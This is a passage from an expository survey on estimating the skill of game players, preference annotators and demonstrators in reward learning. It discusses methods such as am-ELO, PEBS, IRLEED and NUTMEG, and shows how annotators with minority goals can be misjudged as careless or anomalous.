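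The gain in accuracy is harder to explain than the gain in speed. The simulated players followed the older model exactly, so it is surprising that a different model recovered their skill four times as accurately. The newer model may have had more data. LaMar appears to have estimated each player's skill from one game at a time, whereas Xu and Ji describe a dataset with 50 games per player on each board. If they combined those games, the extra data would explain part of the improvement.

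They also analysed 1,133 episodes of play from *Wake: Tales from the Aqualab*, a game about marine ecosystems. The estimated β had a correlation of 0.58 with an episode's total reward. It averaged 1.18 in incomplete episodes, 1.51 in those where the player completed some tasks, and 2.34 in those where the player finished a whole job. Players also tended to take fewer steps per completed task in episodes with higher estimates.

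This is weaker evidence than the Microbes test because the reward was not an independent measure of skill, since the model's action values depend partly on the same rewards. Xu and Ji also selected steps for their effect on reward, keeping only 8,474 of the original 106,315. This removed much of the players' exploration, which might have revealed their effort or goals. Xu and Ji describe the correlation as a check that β is plausible, and caution that it does not show that β measures only ability.

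If goals differ, even a perfect correlation with reward would not validate a measure of skill. Suppose the couriers and porters from the earlier example complete 30 agreement tasks and 10 diverging ones, earning a point for each faster route. On average, skilled couriers would earn 36 points and less skilled couriers 28, while skilled porters would earn 28 and less skilled porters 24. A model that assumed everyone wanted speed would match the points perfectly in its skill estimates, yet it would rate the skilled porters no higher than the less skilled couriers.

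Xu and Ji warn that differences in goals may be confounded with β in LaMar's model, and the warning applies equally to their own model. They acknowledge that a single parameter may not capture differences in strategy, persistence and exploration.

Xu and Ji's method for finding influential steps could help detect the problem. It calculates how much a person's estimated skill would change if one step counted slightly more. On the Big L board, the third to eighth steps most affected the weakest players' estimates, and a wrong move there often made the game impossible to win. An analyst studying a demonstrator could check whether plausible goals conflict on the steps that most lower the skill estimate. For example, if the model assumed that P wanted speed, 9 of P's 12 apparent mistakes would fall on the 10 diverging tasks. This use of the method is an inference that Xu and Ji did not test.

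Another approach is to fit a model to the sequence of actions under each of several possible goals. *Using Markov Decision Processes to Understand Student Thinking in Performance Tasks* (LaMar, 2015) did this for 224 players of SimCityEDU, a city-building game in which students try to reduce pollution while maintaining the power supply. The four candidate goals were to collect medals, simply to win, to cut pollution, and to maintain power. The analysis assigned 128 players to one of these goals, but 53 fitted none. LaMar concluded that the model was probably too simple for many players and suggested adding goals such as keeping the city's residents happy.

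*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) instead uses a person's actions to infer both their reward function and a limit on how much they plan. This avoids a fixed list of goals but requires assumptions about how people plan. It might help with the 53 unclassified players, for whom the four goals had similar probabilities, if they were pursuing a goal missing from the list rather than choosing at random.

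## Estimating the skill of annotators and demonstrators in reward learning

Models of game players can start from rewards defined by the game's rules and score. A company that asks people to compare chatbot answers has to learn the reward function from their votes, which are often also its only evidence of how reliable each voter is. Several recent methods estimate the reward function and the voters' reliability together, and each has to assume something about how much people's goals agree.

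### A separate β for each annotator

The most direct method adds a reliability parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that annotator j prefers answer 1 to answer 2 then follows

logit p = β_j (r₁ − r₂)

Liu, Shi and Sun list several studies that use this formula and interpret β_j as the annotator's reliability or expertise. The rewards r₁ and r₂ are the same for everybody, so the values of β are comparable. Some developers also use β to decide which annotators to ask. If they favour annotators with a high β, people who disagree with the rest will receive fewer questions, and the learned reward will depend even less on what those people want.

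The same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others, so some researchers let β vary with the prompt or with the annotator's background. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes other researchers who adjust β for the type of feedback or the difficulty of the comparison. These models still use the same reward function for everyone, so an annotator who disagrees with the others only about politics would get a high β on recipes and a β near zero on politics.

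Personalised reward models let the weights on an answer's features depend on who is judging it, instead of assuming a shared reward. The version that Liu, Shi and Sun describe has no separate β, so a person with large weights may be consistent or may just care a lot, which is the same trade-off between β and reward as before. They see the central problem as deciding whether to estimate an average reward, one for each group, or one for each person.

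### am-ELO and the anomalous annotator

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing people two models' answers to the same question and recording which they prefer. The usual ranking method, the Elo system from chess, treats all voters alike, and its ratings change if the same votes arrive in a different order. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fitted all the votes at once and gave each annotator k an ability θ_k:

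logit p(model i beats model j) = θ_k (R_i − R_j)

R is a model's score. The symbol θ comes from item response theory, but here it multiplies a difference in value, so it plays the role of β.

Liu, Li and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data from April to June 2023. After they removed annotators with fewer than 50 votes, 4,321 votes from 42 people on 20 models remained. Adding annotators' abilities to the model slightly raised the chance of ranking a random win above a random loss, from 0.749 with ordinary Elo to 0.758, with a reported margin of about 0.007 on each figure.

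As in the earlier models, the sign of ability cannot be determined from the votes alone, so it is unclear which end of the ranking is the top. When the researchers did not constrain the sign, five fits from random starting points produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times. They therefore require the abilities to add up to 1, assuming that most annotators vote responsibly. An annotator with a negative ability then tends to vote for the lower-scoring model. The researchers call these annotators anomalous and propose warning or excluding them.

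To test this, they altered the votes of up to half the annotators, in one condition by reversing every vote that was not a tie. Nearly all the altered annotators received negative abilities, and am-ELO's rankings were much more stable than ordinary Elo's. But someone who sincerely preferred the opposite qualities in an answer would have the same voting record as an annotator whose votes were reversed. The test therefore shows that am-ELO can find people who vote against the ranking, whatever their reasons. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ability parameter mainly measures how sharply annotators discriminate between models and how much they agree with each other.

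### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

When people rate answers from 0 to 100, some are generous and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after a reward model has been trained on everyone's preferences. For rater j,

score = a_j × r(x) + b_j + error

where r(x) is the shared model's reward for answer x, b_j is the rater's general generosity, and the slope a_j is how strongly their scores respond to the reward. Few people give enough ratings to estimate these numbers well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters:

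adjusted a_j = ω_j × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (average)

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, and V_j is the uncertainty in the estimate of rater j's slope. The method treats b_j the same way.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings by people from 75 countries. Giving each of 1,394 raters their own slope and offset, instead of using one pair for everybody, reduced the typical error in predicting a new score from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6 percent. On PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the reduction was 9.7 percent. Most of the gain on PRISM came from adjusting for generosity. Adjusting b_j alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent, while adjusting a_j alone reduced it by 0.7 percent.

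The method predicted the preferred answer in a pair 68.3 percent of the time with or without the correction, because a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. Only a negative slope could represent a rater who consistently disagrees with the shared reward, but the adjustment pulls slopes toward the average, which can make a negative slope positive. If a rater's own slope is −4, the average is 6 and ω is 0.5, the adjusted slope is 1, so the model treats an opponent of the majority view as a weak supporter.

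Only one of the 1,394 raters kept a negative slope after the adjustment, which suggests that complete opposition to the shared reward is rare in PRISM, although the adjustment may have hidden other cases. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in raters' values and little to noise in their ratings. A shallow slope is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The correction made predictions worse for 28 percent of raters, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities when unusual opinions matter.

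### Item response models for crowds

If nobody knows the correct labels for a set of photographs, an analyst can treat them as a test with a missing answer key. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, model the probability that annotator j gives item i its true label as

p = c_i + (1 − c_i) / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

where c_i is the chance of guessing correctly, and a, b and θ are the usual discrimination, difficulty and ability. They also fitted simpler versions without guessing or discrimination. The procedure starts from the majority vote on each item, estimates abilities and difficulties from those labels, uses them to revise the labels, and repeats.

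Starting from the majority vote also guards against a reversed answer key. Wullschleger and colleagues argue that a reversal is likely only if more than half the labels are wrong, which would make the data useless anyway.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested the models on six datasets that also had expert-confirmed labels, including animal photographs, music genres and film reviews. On five of the six, the models estimated annotators' abilities reliably, judged against versions of the models that were given the expert labels. Item response models also inferred the labels most accurately on four datasets, though by small margins. The conditions were favourable, since the majority vote was right on 70 to 99 percent of items, depending on the dataset. They warn that the ability estimates could be biased against people with valid minority views.

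That warning applies to a family of methods going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, explains that these methods assume one hidden label per item and treat any departure from it as noise.

### Demonstrators who misjudge a shared reward

For demonstrations, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for two kinds of imperfection. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the reward function and policy

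r_i(s,a) = (w + ε_i) · f(s,a)

p(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s,a))

where f lists the features of an action, w holds the weights of the true reward, and Q_i is the value of an action under r_i. The deviation ε_i is the demonstrator's error in judging the true reward, and β_i is the precision of their choices. There is one true reward for everybody, so the method interprets a difference in goals as a mistake about the goal.

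The demonstrations cannot determine how to divide w + ε_i into the shared reward w and the individual deviation ε_i. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the model could set the shared reward to zero and give every demonstrator a completely different deviation. To discourage this, they penalize large deviations, which amounts to assuming that people's goals are similar.

Suppose three drivers want only speed and one wants only safety, each with goal weights of length 1. In a simplified version of the penalty, the shared weights minimize the sum of squared deviations, so they are the average of the four drivers' weights, 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for safety. The weights of each driver who wants speed then deviate from this average by a length of 0.35, and those of the driver who wants safety by 1.06. The model fits all four drivers perfectly, but it rates the one who wants safety as three times as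 inaccurate as the others. It also reports the average as the true reward, although none of the drivers wants that mixture.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED on simulated groups of five demonstrators on a grid. Each demonstrator had random errors centred on the same true reward, and the tests varied the size of these errors and the precision of the demonstrators' choices. On average, IRLEED's policies performed 30 percent better than those from a standard method that treated all demonstrations as equally good. In two simulated control tasks, adding IRLEED's expertise estimates to a learning algorithm improved its results whenever the demonstrators were flawed, and made almost no difference when they were good.

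Another test used two Atari games and combined demonstrations from a trained program with recordings of skilled people. The table shows the average game score. IQ is the same learning algorithm without expertise estimates. ILEED is an earlier method that estimates expertise but copies actions without modelling their consequences.

| Game and training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
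| Space Invaders, program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and people | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

With both sources, IRLEED's scores were on average 17 percent higher than IQ's and 41 percent higher than ILEED's. But the human recordings came from browser screenshots, with different colours and timing from the simulated game, and all three methods did badly when they learned from these recordings alone. A method that gave these recordings less weight would be correcting for the recording problem as well as the players' skill. The test also used the game score as its only measure of success, so it could not show what happens when demonstrators have different goals. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked only on the grid whether the method recovers the true reward, and they offer no guarantee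 that it does.

### How a minority preference becomes a low score

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla compare two language models on the same 100 prompts. Model X gives blunt advice and model Y gives cautious advice. Ana and Ben each vote for X 80 times, and Carla votes for X 10 times. Under am-ELO's formula, the logit of each person's rate of voting for X is their ability multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. The three logits add up to 0.575 and the abilities must add up to 1, so the difference in score is 0.575. Dividing each person's logit by this difference gives their ability.

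| | Votes for X | Logit | Ability with one shared reward | Interpretation with separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 1.39 | 2.4 | Prefers blunt advice, β = 1.39 |
| Ben | 80 | 1.39 | 2.4 | Prefers blunt advice, β = 1.39 |
| Carla | 10 | −2.20 | −3.8 | Prefers cautious advice, β = 2.20 |

Both interpretations fit the votes perfectly. Carla is an anomalous annotator if all three share one reward, but she is the most consistent of them if they have separate goals and the choice matters equally to each. Excluding her raises X's share of the votes from 57 to 80 percent. Keeping her in the model with a negative ability is worse for her, because each of her votes for Y then counts as evidence that X is better.

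Requiring the abilities to add up to 1 favours the side whose logits have the larger total magnitude, and that side can be one very consistent person rather than the majority. If Carla had voted for Y 95 times instead of 90, the logits would add up to −0.17, giving Ana and Ben abilities of −8.1 each and Carla an ability of 17.1. The ranking would reverse, and Ana and Ben would become the anomalous annotators even though their votes hadn't changed.

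Partial disagreement is probably more common than complete opposition, and harder to notice. Suppose Carla judges 100 pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer is better by anyone's standards, and she picks the others' favourite 45 times. In the other 50, bluntness and caution conflict, and she picks the others' favourite 5 times. If the score differences are all the same size, her 50 agreements out of 100 give her an estimated ability of zero, the same as someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

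Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured this effect in simulation. They created 150 annotators, four fifths in a majority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. The groups had different true labels on some items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. Their model gives every item a separate true label for each group, like the separate answer keys for students. Its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a well-known model that allows only one true label per item. Correlations were about the same for both groups, so assuming a single truth made the estimates worse for the majority as well. Ivey and colleagues point out that a researcher could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

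Their model requires each annotator's group to be known in advance, and assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label when trying. If the groups are unknown, comparisons between two answers may not reveal them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that such comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if each person makes only one comparison, and half of them would rank three answers A, B, C while the other half would rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everybody guessed. Full rankings would distinguish these groups from guessing, because only two of the six possible orders would appear.

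### When a task has a right answer

Defenders of these methods can reply that many labelling tasks do have a right answer. The species shown in a photograph doesn't depend on the annotator's values, and the labels of someone who often misidentifies species should count for less. Treating every mistake as a point of view would also do harm. Ivey and colleagues note that models trained on all the raw labels probably give too much weight to errors and spam.

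Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, adapt an older three-part scale to decide when disagreement is noise.

| Kind of content | Example | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Counting how often a name appears in a document | Somebody made a mistake |
| Latent pattern | Saying what an image shows | A mistake, or a truly ambiguous image |
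| Latent projective | Judging whether a remark is sexist | Different experiences and beliefs, with some mistakes |

They treat only manifest tasks as having a single true label. Agreement alone does not show that a task has such a label, because strict instructions can produce agreement artificially. In one case they describe, researchers classifying violence on television reached high agreement, but the classification scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

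As a working rule, then, a comparison has a right answer if instructions can settle it without reference to the annotator's values, and if that answer still measures what the developer wants to know. The developer should apply the rule to each comparison, because one dataset can contain some comparisons with right answers and some without. In PRISM, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office at the time, so the choice between them tests the annotator's care and knowledge. Another person asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model declined to give an opinion. Careful people can disagree about whether that was a good answer.

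### Annotations without a stable preference

Some votes may reflect neither skill nor a goal. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answered questions they had no opinion on, and distinguishes four kinds of annotation. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. The annotator forms a constructed preference on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task. A genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes.

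In the PRISM dataset, researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated an answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement.

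On three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings in PluriHarms, 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a rephrased version.

A single β hides such patterns. Suppose an annotator picks the answer they prefer 90 percent of the time on 50 comparisons they care about, and answers at random on 50 comparisons of greetings. If we assume a value gap of 1 in every comparison, their overall rate of 70 percent gives a β of 0.85, while the first 50 comparisons alone would give 2.2. The model would then give too little weight to their answers on the first 50 comparisons and too much to the rest.

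Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict annotators. The researchers acknowledge that whether such filtering produces better reward models is an open question.

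### Checks before down-weighting anyone

The following checks combine these findings with the earlier methods from testing. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on annotators.

1. **Check the uncertainty.** If the score differences are equal, an annotator who truly agrees with the ranking 60 percent of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of a negative ability estimate after 50 votes.
2. **Separate the comparisons that have a right answer.** Use them, along with golden questions on which all plausible goals agree, to measure skill.
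3. **Repeat some comparisons.** Show them again later, with the answers in the opposite order, and include some prompts with different wording but the same meaning.
4. **Look at where the disagreements fall.** Disagreements that cluster on one topic or one quality of the answers suggest a different goal. Fit a model that gives the person their own goal weights, and see whether it predicts their votes on new comparisons.
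5. **Ask for reasons.** In a study of posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words as their evidence. Some had highlighted exactly the same words. That is hard to explain by careless reading.
6. **Compare the results with and without the person.** Report how many verdicts change and whose views disappear.

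The second and third checks together separate the main explanations.

| Comparisons on which goals agree | Repeated comparisons | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Same choices each time | A different goal, or a different reading of the question | Keep the votes and model the goal separately |
| Mostly right | Choices change on some topics | No stable preference on those topics | Down-weight those votes only |
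| About half right | Choices change throughout | Carelessness or low skill | Down-weight the person |
| Mostly wrong | Same choices each time | Reversed buttons, misread instructions, sabotage, or a goal missing from the list | Ask the person before using the votes |

Carla belongs in the first row, along with anyone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect such differences, because these annotators apply their own reading reliably. They recommend tests for DIF and interviews about how people understood the criterion. If the annotators read the question differently than the developer intended, the developer should rewrite it and collect the votes again. If they understood it and still disagreed, the developer has to decide whose preferences the reward function should represent.

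## Where demonstrators differ from test takers

A developer who gives Carla her own goal weights still needs to check whether they are right. Test developers can usually compare a measure with something outside the test, as LaMar did by comparing skill in the Microbes game with answers to a later biology test. An outside measure of people's goals is rarely available. Several other assumptions that work well enough for test takers also fail for demonstrators. Most of the fixes suggested here are inferences from testing, and nobody has tried them together on demonstrators.

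### No outside record of a person's goals

A demonstrator's beliefs are easier to check than their goals. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012), 25 people steered a spaceship by pressing buttons and reported what they thought each button did. The beliefs a model inferred from their actions matched these reports in 73 percent of flight plans. Among 127 students who played Microbes, the inferred beliefs also predicted ability on a later test.

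No later test can show whether a driver wanted safety. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied simulated demonstrators because researchers cannot access any real person's true reward function. A supervisor has three imperfect substitutes for that function: the goals drivers state, the goals the supervisor assigns, and the drivers' later endorsement of what the model inferred.

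Asking drivers what they want is easy, but they may give the answer they think the supervisor prefers. Errors in their statements also make a good method look worse than it is. Suppose an analyst infers the right goal from choices for 90 percent of drivers, and 80 percent of drivers state their goal correctly. If there are two possible goals and the errors are independent, the two sources agree for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of drivers. Agreement would also be 74 percent if the statements were 90 percent accurate and the inferences 80 percent, so it doesn't show which source is more accurate.

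Assigning drivers a goal gives the analyst a known right answer, provided that they understand the goal and the payment for achieving it outweighs their own goals. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes showing people recordings of several attempts and asking which best achieves the assigned goal. Systematic differences in their answers would suggest that they had not all adopted the same goal. But a method that recovers assigned goals may still miss the goals drivers already have at work.

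Later endorsement does concern the driver's own goals. The supervisor could show a driver how a robot would act on the inferred goal and ask whether that is what the driver wants. However, the driver may approve of anything that looks sensible, and the answer is another choice by the same person, who can make mistakes. A stricter version would show the driver two unlabelled robots, one following the inferred goal and the other following the closest rival goal, on new tasks where they act differently. If the driver makes five such comparisons and judges each with 90 percent accuracy, the majority of the answers would favour the wrong robot 0.9 percent of the time. With 70 percent accuracy, this would happen 16 percent of the time.

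Assigning goals to demonstrators is therefore the best way to test a method, and blind endorsement is the best way to check a conclusion about one person. Stated goals are weaker evidence than either, but they can reveal a goal missing from the analyst's list.

### False beliefs that look like goals

An examiner can correctly score a student's wrong answer without knowing what misconception caused it, but a demonstrator with a misconception can appear to have a different goal. Suppose another driver, M, wants speed but wrongly believes that the robot moves very slowly whenever people are nearby. The faster route passes people on all 10 diverging tasks, so M avoids it nine times in ten, just as P does. An analyst who assumes that M knows the true travel times will conclude that M wants safety.

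One response is to infer beliefs and goals together:

Pr(belief, goal | actions) ∝ Pr(actions | belief, goal) × Pr(belief, goal)

Suppose half of all drivers want safety and half want speed, and a tenth of those who want speed have M's false belief. All of them act on their goals and beliefs with 90 percent accuracy. After M has avoided the faster route on 9 of 10 diverging tasks, the analyst can practically rule out that M wants speed and knows the travel times. That leaves a 91 percent probability that M wants safety and a 9 percent probability that M wants speed but has the false belief. More tasks of the same kind will not change these figures, because both explanations predict the same choices.

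In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied a case where behaviour reveals more. A student looking for lunch passes a Korean food truck, walks around a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. The detour is informative because the student made the effort to look, then turned back after seeing what was there.

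The researchers compared a model of this reasoning with the average judgements of 16 people in 73 such scenes.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desires | Correlation with judgements of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Infers beliefs and desires together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes that the student's beliefs are true | 0.72 | −0.02 |

Leaving out false beliefs therefore also made the model worse at predicting judgements of desires. But the student was a triangle on a screen with no real desires, so the study shows how people attribute goals but not how often they are right. Even models built for this purpose may exclude M's situation. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a joint formula for goals and beliefs, then simplifies it by assuming the person being watched knows the environment perfectly.

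Another approach is to learn the person's beliefs first, on tasks where the goal is known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate what a person thinks each action will do, then use those beliefs to interpret the person's actions on tasks with unknown goals. A single known task is not enough, because anything the person does there is consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people's only errors are mistaking one action for another, as when someone confuses two buttons.

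In simulations, a standard method learned the wrong rewards from demonstrators with false beliefs, but learned accurate ones once Reddy and colleagues gave it their estimates of those beliefs. They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and software could use these beliefs to infer where a player was trying to go and steer there. Their method for estimating beliefs assumes that the beliefs do not change and that people act almost optimally on them.

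The supervisor could correct M's belief by having M drive and time both routes, then check the correction by asking M to predict travel times for a few new tasks. In the example, the odds before the correction were 10 to 1 in favour of a safety goal. Each time M takes the faster route on a diverging task after the correction, the odds shift ninefold towards speed, so two such choices make a speed goal 89 percent likely. The supervisor should provide accident figures along with the travel times, because a lesson about time alone might suggest to M that the supervisor wants speed.

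If M predicts the times correctly and still takes the longer route, a false belief about time is no longer a good explanation. M might have another false belief, for example about how often accidents happen, so the supervisor should check each belief that could account for the choice.

### Skill that depends on the goal

An exam board assumes that the ability it measures on anchor questions is the same ability candidates use on the rest of the test. This assumption may fail for demonstrators, because people practise what they value. Suppose couriers have spent years judging which route is faster, and porters judging which is safer. The table shows their success rates on tasks with an assigned goal.

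| | Told to go fast | Told to go safely |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 90% | 70% |
| Porters | 70% | 90% |

Couriers look 1.35 logits more skilled than porters if the supervisor uses the first kind of task as an anchor, and 1.35 logits less skilled if the supervisor uses the second.

This error also biases the estimate of what people want. When each group pursues its own goal on a diverging task, both are 90 percent accurate, a logit of 2.20. An analyst who used the speed anchors estimates the porters' β at only 0.85, so explaining their choices requires a gap in value between the routes of 2.20/0.85 = 2.6, compared with 1 for couriers. The analyst will conclude that porters care 2.6 times as much about safety as couriers do about speed, when the groups differ only in what they have practised.

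Agreement tasks without an assigned goal avoid this problem, since everyone can use the skill they have practised, but they can create another. A driver might want speed but be much better at recognising the safer route. On agreement tasks the safer route is also the faster one, so the driver can look for safety and be right 90 percent of the time. On diverging tasks the driver has to judge speed directly and is right only 70 percent of the time. In the model with a weight for each feature, these success rates give a weight of 1.52 on speed and 0.68 on safety. The driver therefore seems to care about safety almost half as much as speed, despite using it only as a clue to which route is faster.

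The best fix is to assign both goals to every demonstrator, in random order, and estimate a separate skill for each goal. When scoring a demonstrator against a possible goal, the analyst should then use that person's estimated skill at that goal.

| Success rates the analyst assumes | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|
| 90% at both goals | 43 million to 1 |
| 90% at safety, 70% at speed | 2,800 to 1 |
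| 70% at both goals | 880 to 1 |

The conclusion about the porter's goal is the same in every row. Goal-dependent skill therefore distorts comparisons of skill, and of how much people care, more than it interferes with identifying goals, as long as people do better than chance at each goal. But the repair needs twice as many anchor tasks, and drivers may not try as hard at a goal they do not share. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is in real demonstrators.

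Skill can vary with the situation as well as the goal. Lerner replaces the single β with a function of the state, β(s), so a driver could be expert in wide aisles and clumsy near the loading bay. One person's data is not enough to separate this kind of skill from reward, so Lerner assumes several people share one reward function. The paper is mostly theory, with limited preliminary results from a simulated grid.

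### Dependent choices and learning

Test developers normally write questions that candidates can answer separately, and they assume that ability stays the same during the test. A driver's choices, however, may depend on one another. Models based on Markov decision processes allow for one kind of dependence, since the current state can record the results of earlier actions, but they do not usually represent habit. Suppose a driver with P's success rate decides how to drive at the start of each batch of five tasks and does not reconsider until the next batch. Thirty tasks then contain only six separate decisions, so the standard error of the driver's estimated skill rises from 0.61 to 1.36.

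People also improve with practice, and this can look like a difference in goals. For example, a new driver who wants speed might improve steadily from a 50 percent success rate to 90 percent over 40 tasks. If the 30 agreement tasks come first, the driver takes the faster route on about 65 percent of them and on 85 percent of the diverging tasks that follow. A model that assumes constant skill then gives the driver a weight of 1.18 on speed and −0.56 on safety, so the driver's improvement appears as a preference for danger. Mixing the two kinds of task in random order would prevent this error.

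Giles and Chan tested the effect of overlooking a demonstrator's learning. Their simulated demonstrators started without knowing the value of any action, updated their estimates after each attempt, and chose actions by the softmax rule. On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, the observer initially gave each function a probability of 4 percent. After 181 attempts, an observer who assumed that the demonstrator was not learning still gave the correct function barely more than 4 percent. Observers who allowed for learning but had the details wrong usually did much better. For one type of learner, they gave the correct function at least 20 percent in most of the settings tested.

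The wrong assumption did the most harm in the early attempts, before the demonstrators' behaviour had settled. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

However, discarding the rehearsal can waste information. In one example from the same paper, a demonstrator has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer their taste in fruit from their choices. A learner who presses a button, gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. On the grid, learners were more informative than experienced demonstrators when β was low and less informative when β was high. These results all come from simulation, and applying them to real people would require a reasonable model of how those people learn.

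Attention can also come and go. Kang (2025), in *A Latent Markov Model for Noninvariant Measurements*, represents this with hidden states that can change from one question to the next. If S_j is a person's state on question j and X_j is what they do there, the model is

p(X, S) = p(S₁) × Π p(S_j | S_{j−1}) × Π p(X_j | S_j)

The first product starts at the second question, and the other covers every question. The probabilities in the last term can vary by question as well as by state, so the model distinguishes a hard question from a lapse in attention.

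Kang applied the model to the science answers of American students who took PISA in 2015. In one set of 17 questions and 1,137 students, Kang found a low-effort state, in which students spent an average of 50 seconds and took 12 actions per question, and an effortful state, in which they spent 85 seconds and took 51 actions. From one question to the next, students in the low-effort state had a 70 percent chance of staying in it, while those in the effortful state had a 91 percent chance of staying there.

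If a driver switched between two such states at the same rates, they would be attentive about 77 percent of the time in the long run. With a success rate of 90 percent when attentive and 50 percent otherwise, the driver would average 81 percent. A single β would then be 1.44, which understates the driver's skill when attentive (2.20) and doesn't show the lapses.

In Kang's simulations, the model identified people's states correctly 91 percent of the time with three states, but only 60 percent with five. An older model did not account for differences between questions, and its errors did not shrink as the sample grew from 100 people to 500. It also needed four or five states for the PISA questions above, while the new model needed two or three. The older model would be especially risky with drivers if the diverging tasks came in a block, because P's sudden switch to slower routes could look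 like a change of mental state when only the tasks had changed.

### When the choice rule is wrong

In testing, a response curve with the wrong shape can produce false signs of DIF or extra latent classes, but it doesn't change the answer key. In preference learning, the analyst uses the choice rule to infer the goal, so an error in the rule can change what the demonstrator appears to want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which of these errors are harmless. It assumes the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, so its results are not due to limited data.

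Their results for an analyst who uses the softmax rule are as follows.

| What the analyst gets wrong | What the analyst can still recover |
|---|---|
| The value of β, even if it varies with the goal | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The form of the rule, if every action has some chance and the best actions are always the most likely | The correct best policies |
| How much the demonstrator discounts the future | Nothing guaranteed, however small the error |
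| What the demonstrator's actions lead to | Nothing guaranteed, however small the error |

An error in β only rescales the rewards, so we can still tell what the driver is trying to do. But it distorts measurements of skill and comparisons of how much two people care, since both depend on the size of the rewards.

The second row covers many kinds of imperfect choice. With two routes, the driver only has to take each at least occasionally and the better one more than half the time, which is close to the constraint β ≥ 0. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification. An analyst should therefore avoid modeling even an expert as choosing perfectly.

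A small example shows how the results about discounting arise. Suppose one route gives a driver a reward of −90 now and 101 at the next step, while the alternative is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route is worth −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9. An analyst who assumes this discount factor and sees a driver with β = 1 take the route 71 percent of the time might infer these rewards. But if the driver's discount factor is really 0.89, the same rewards make the route worth −0.11, which is less than the alternative that the driver usually rejects.

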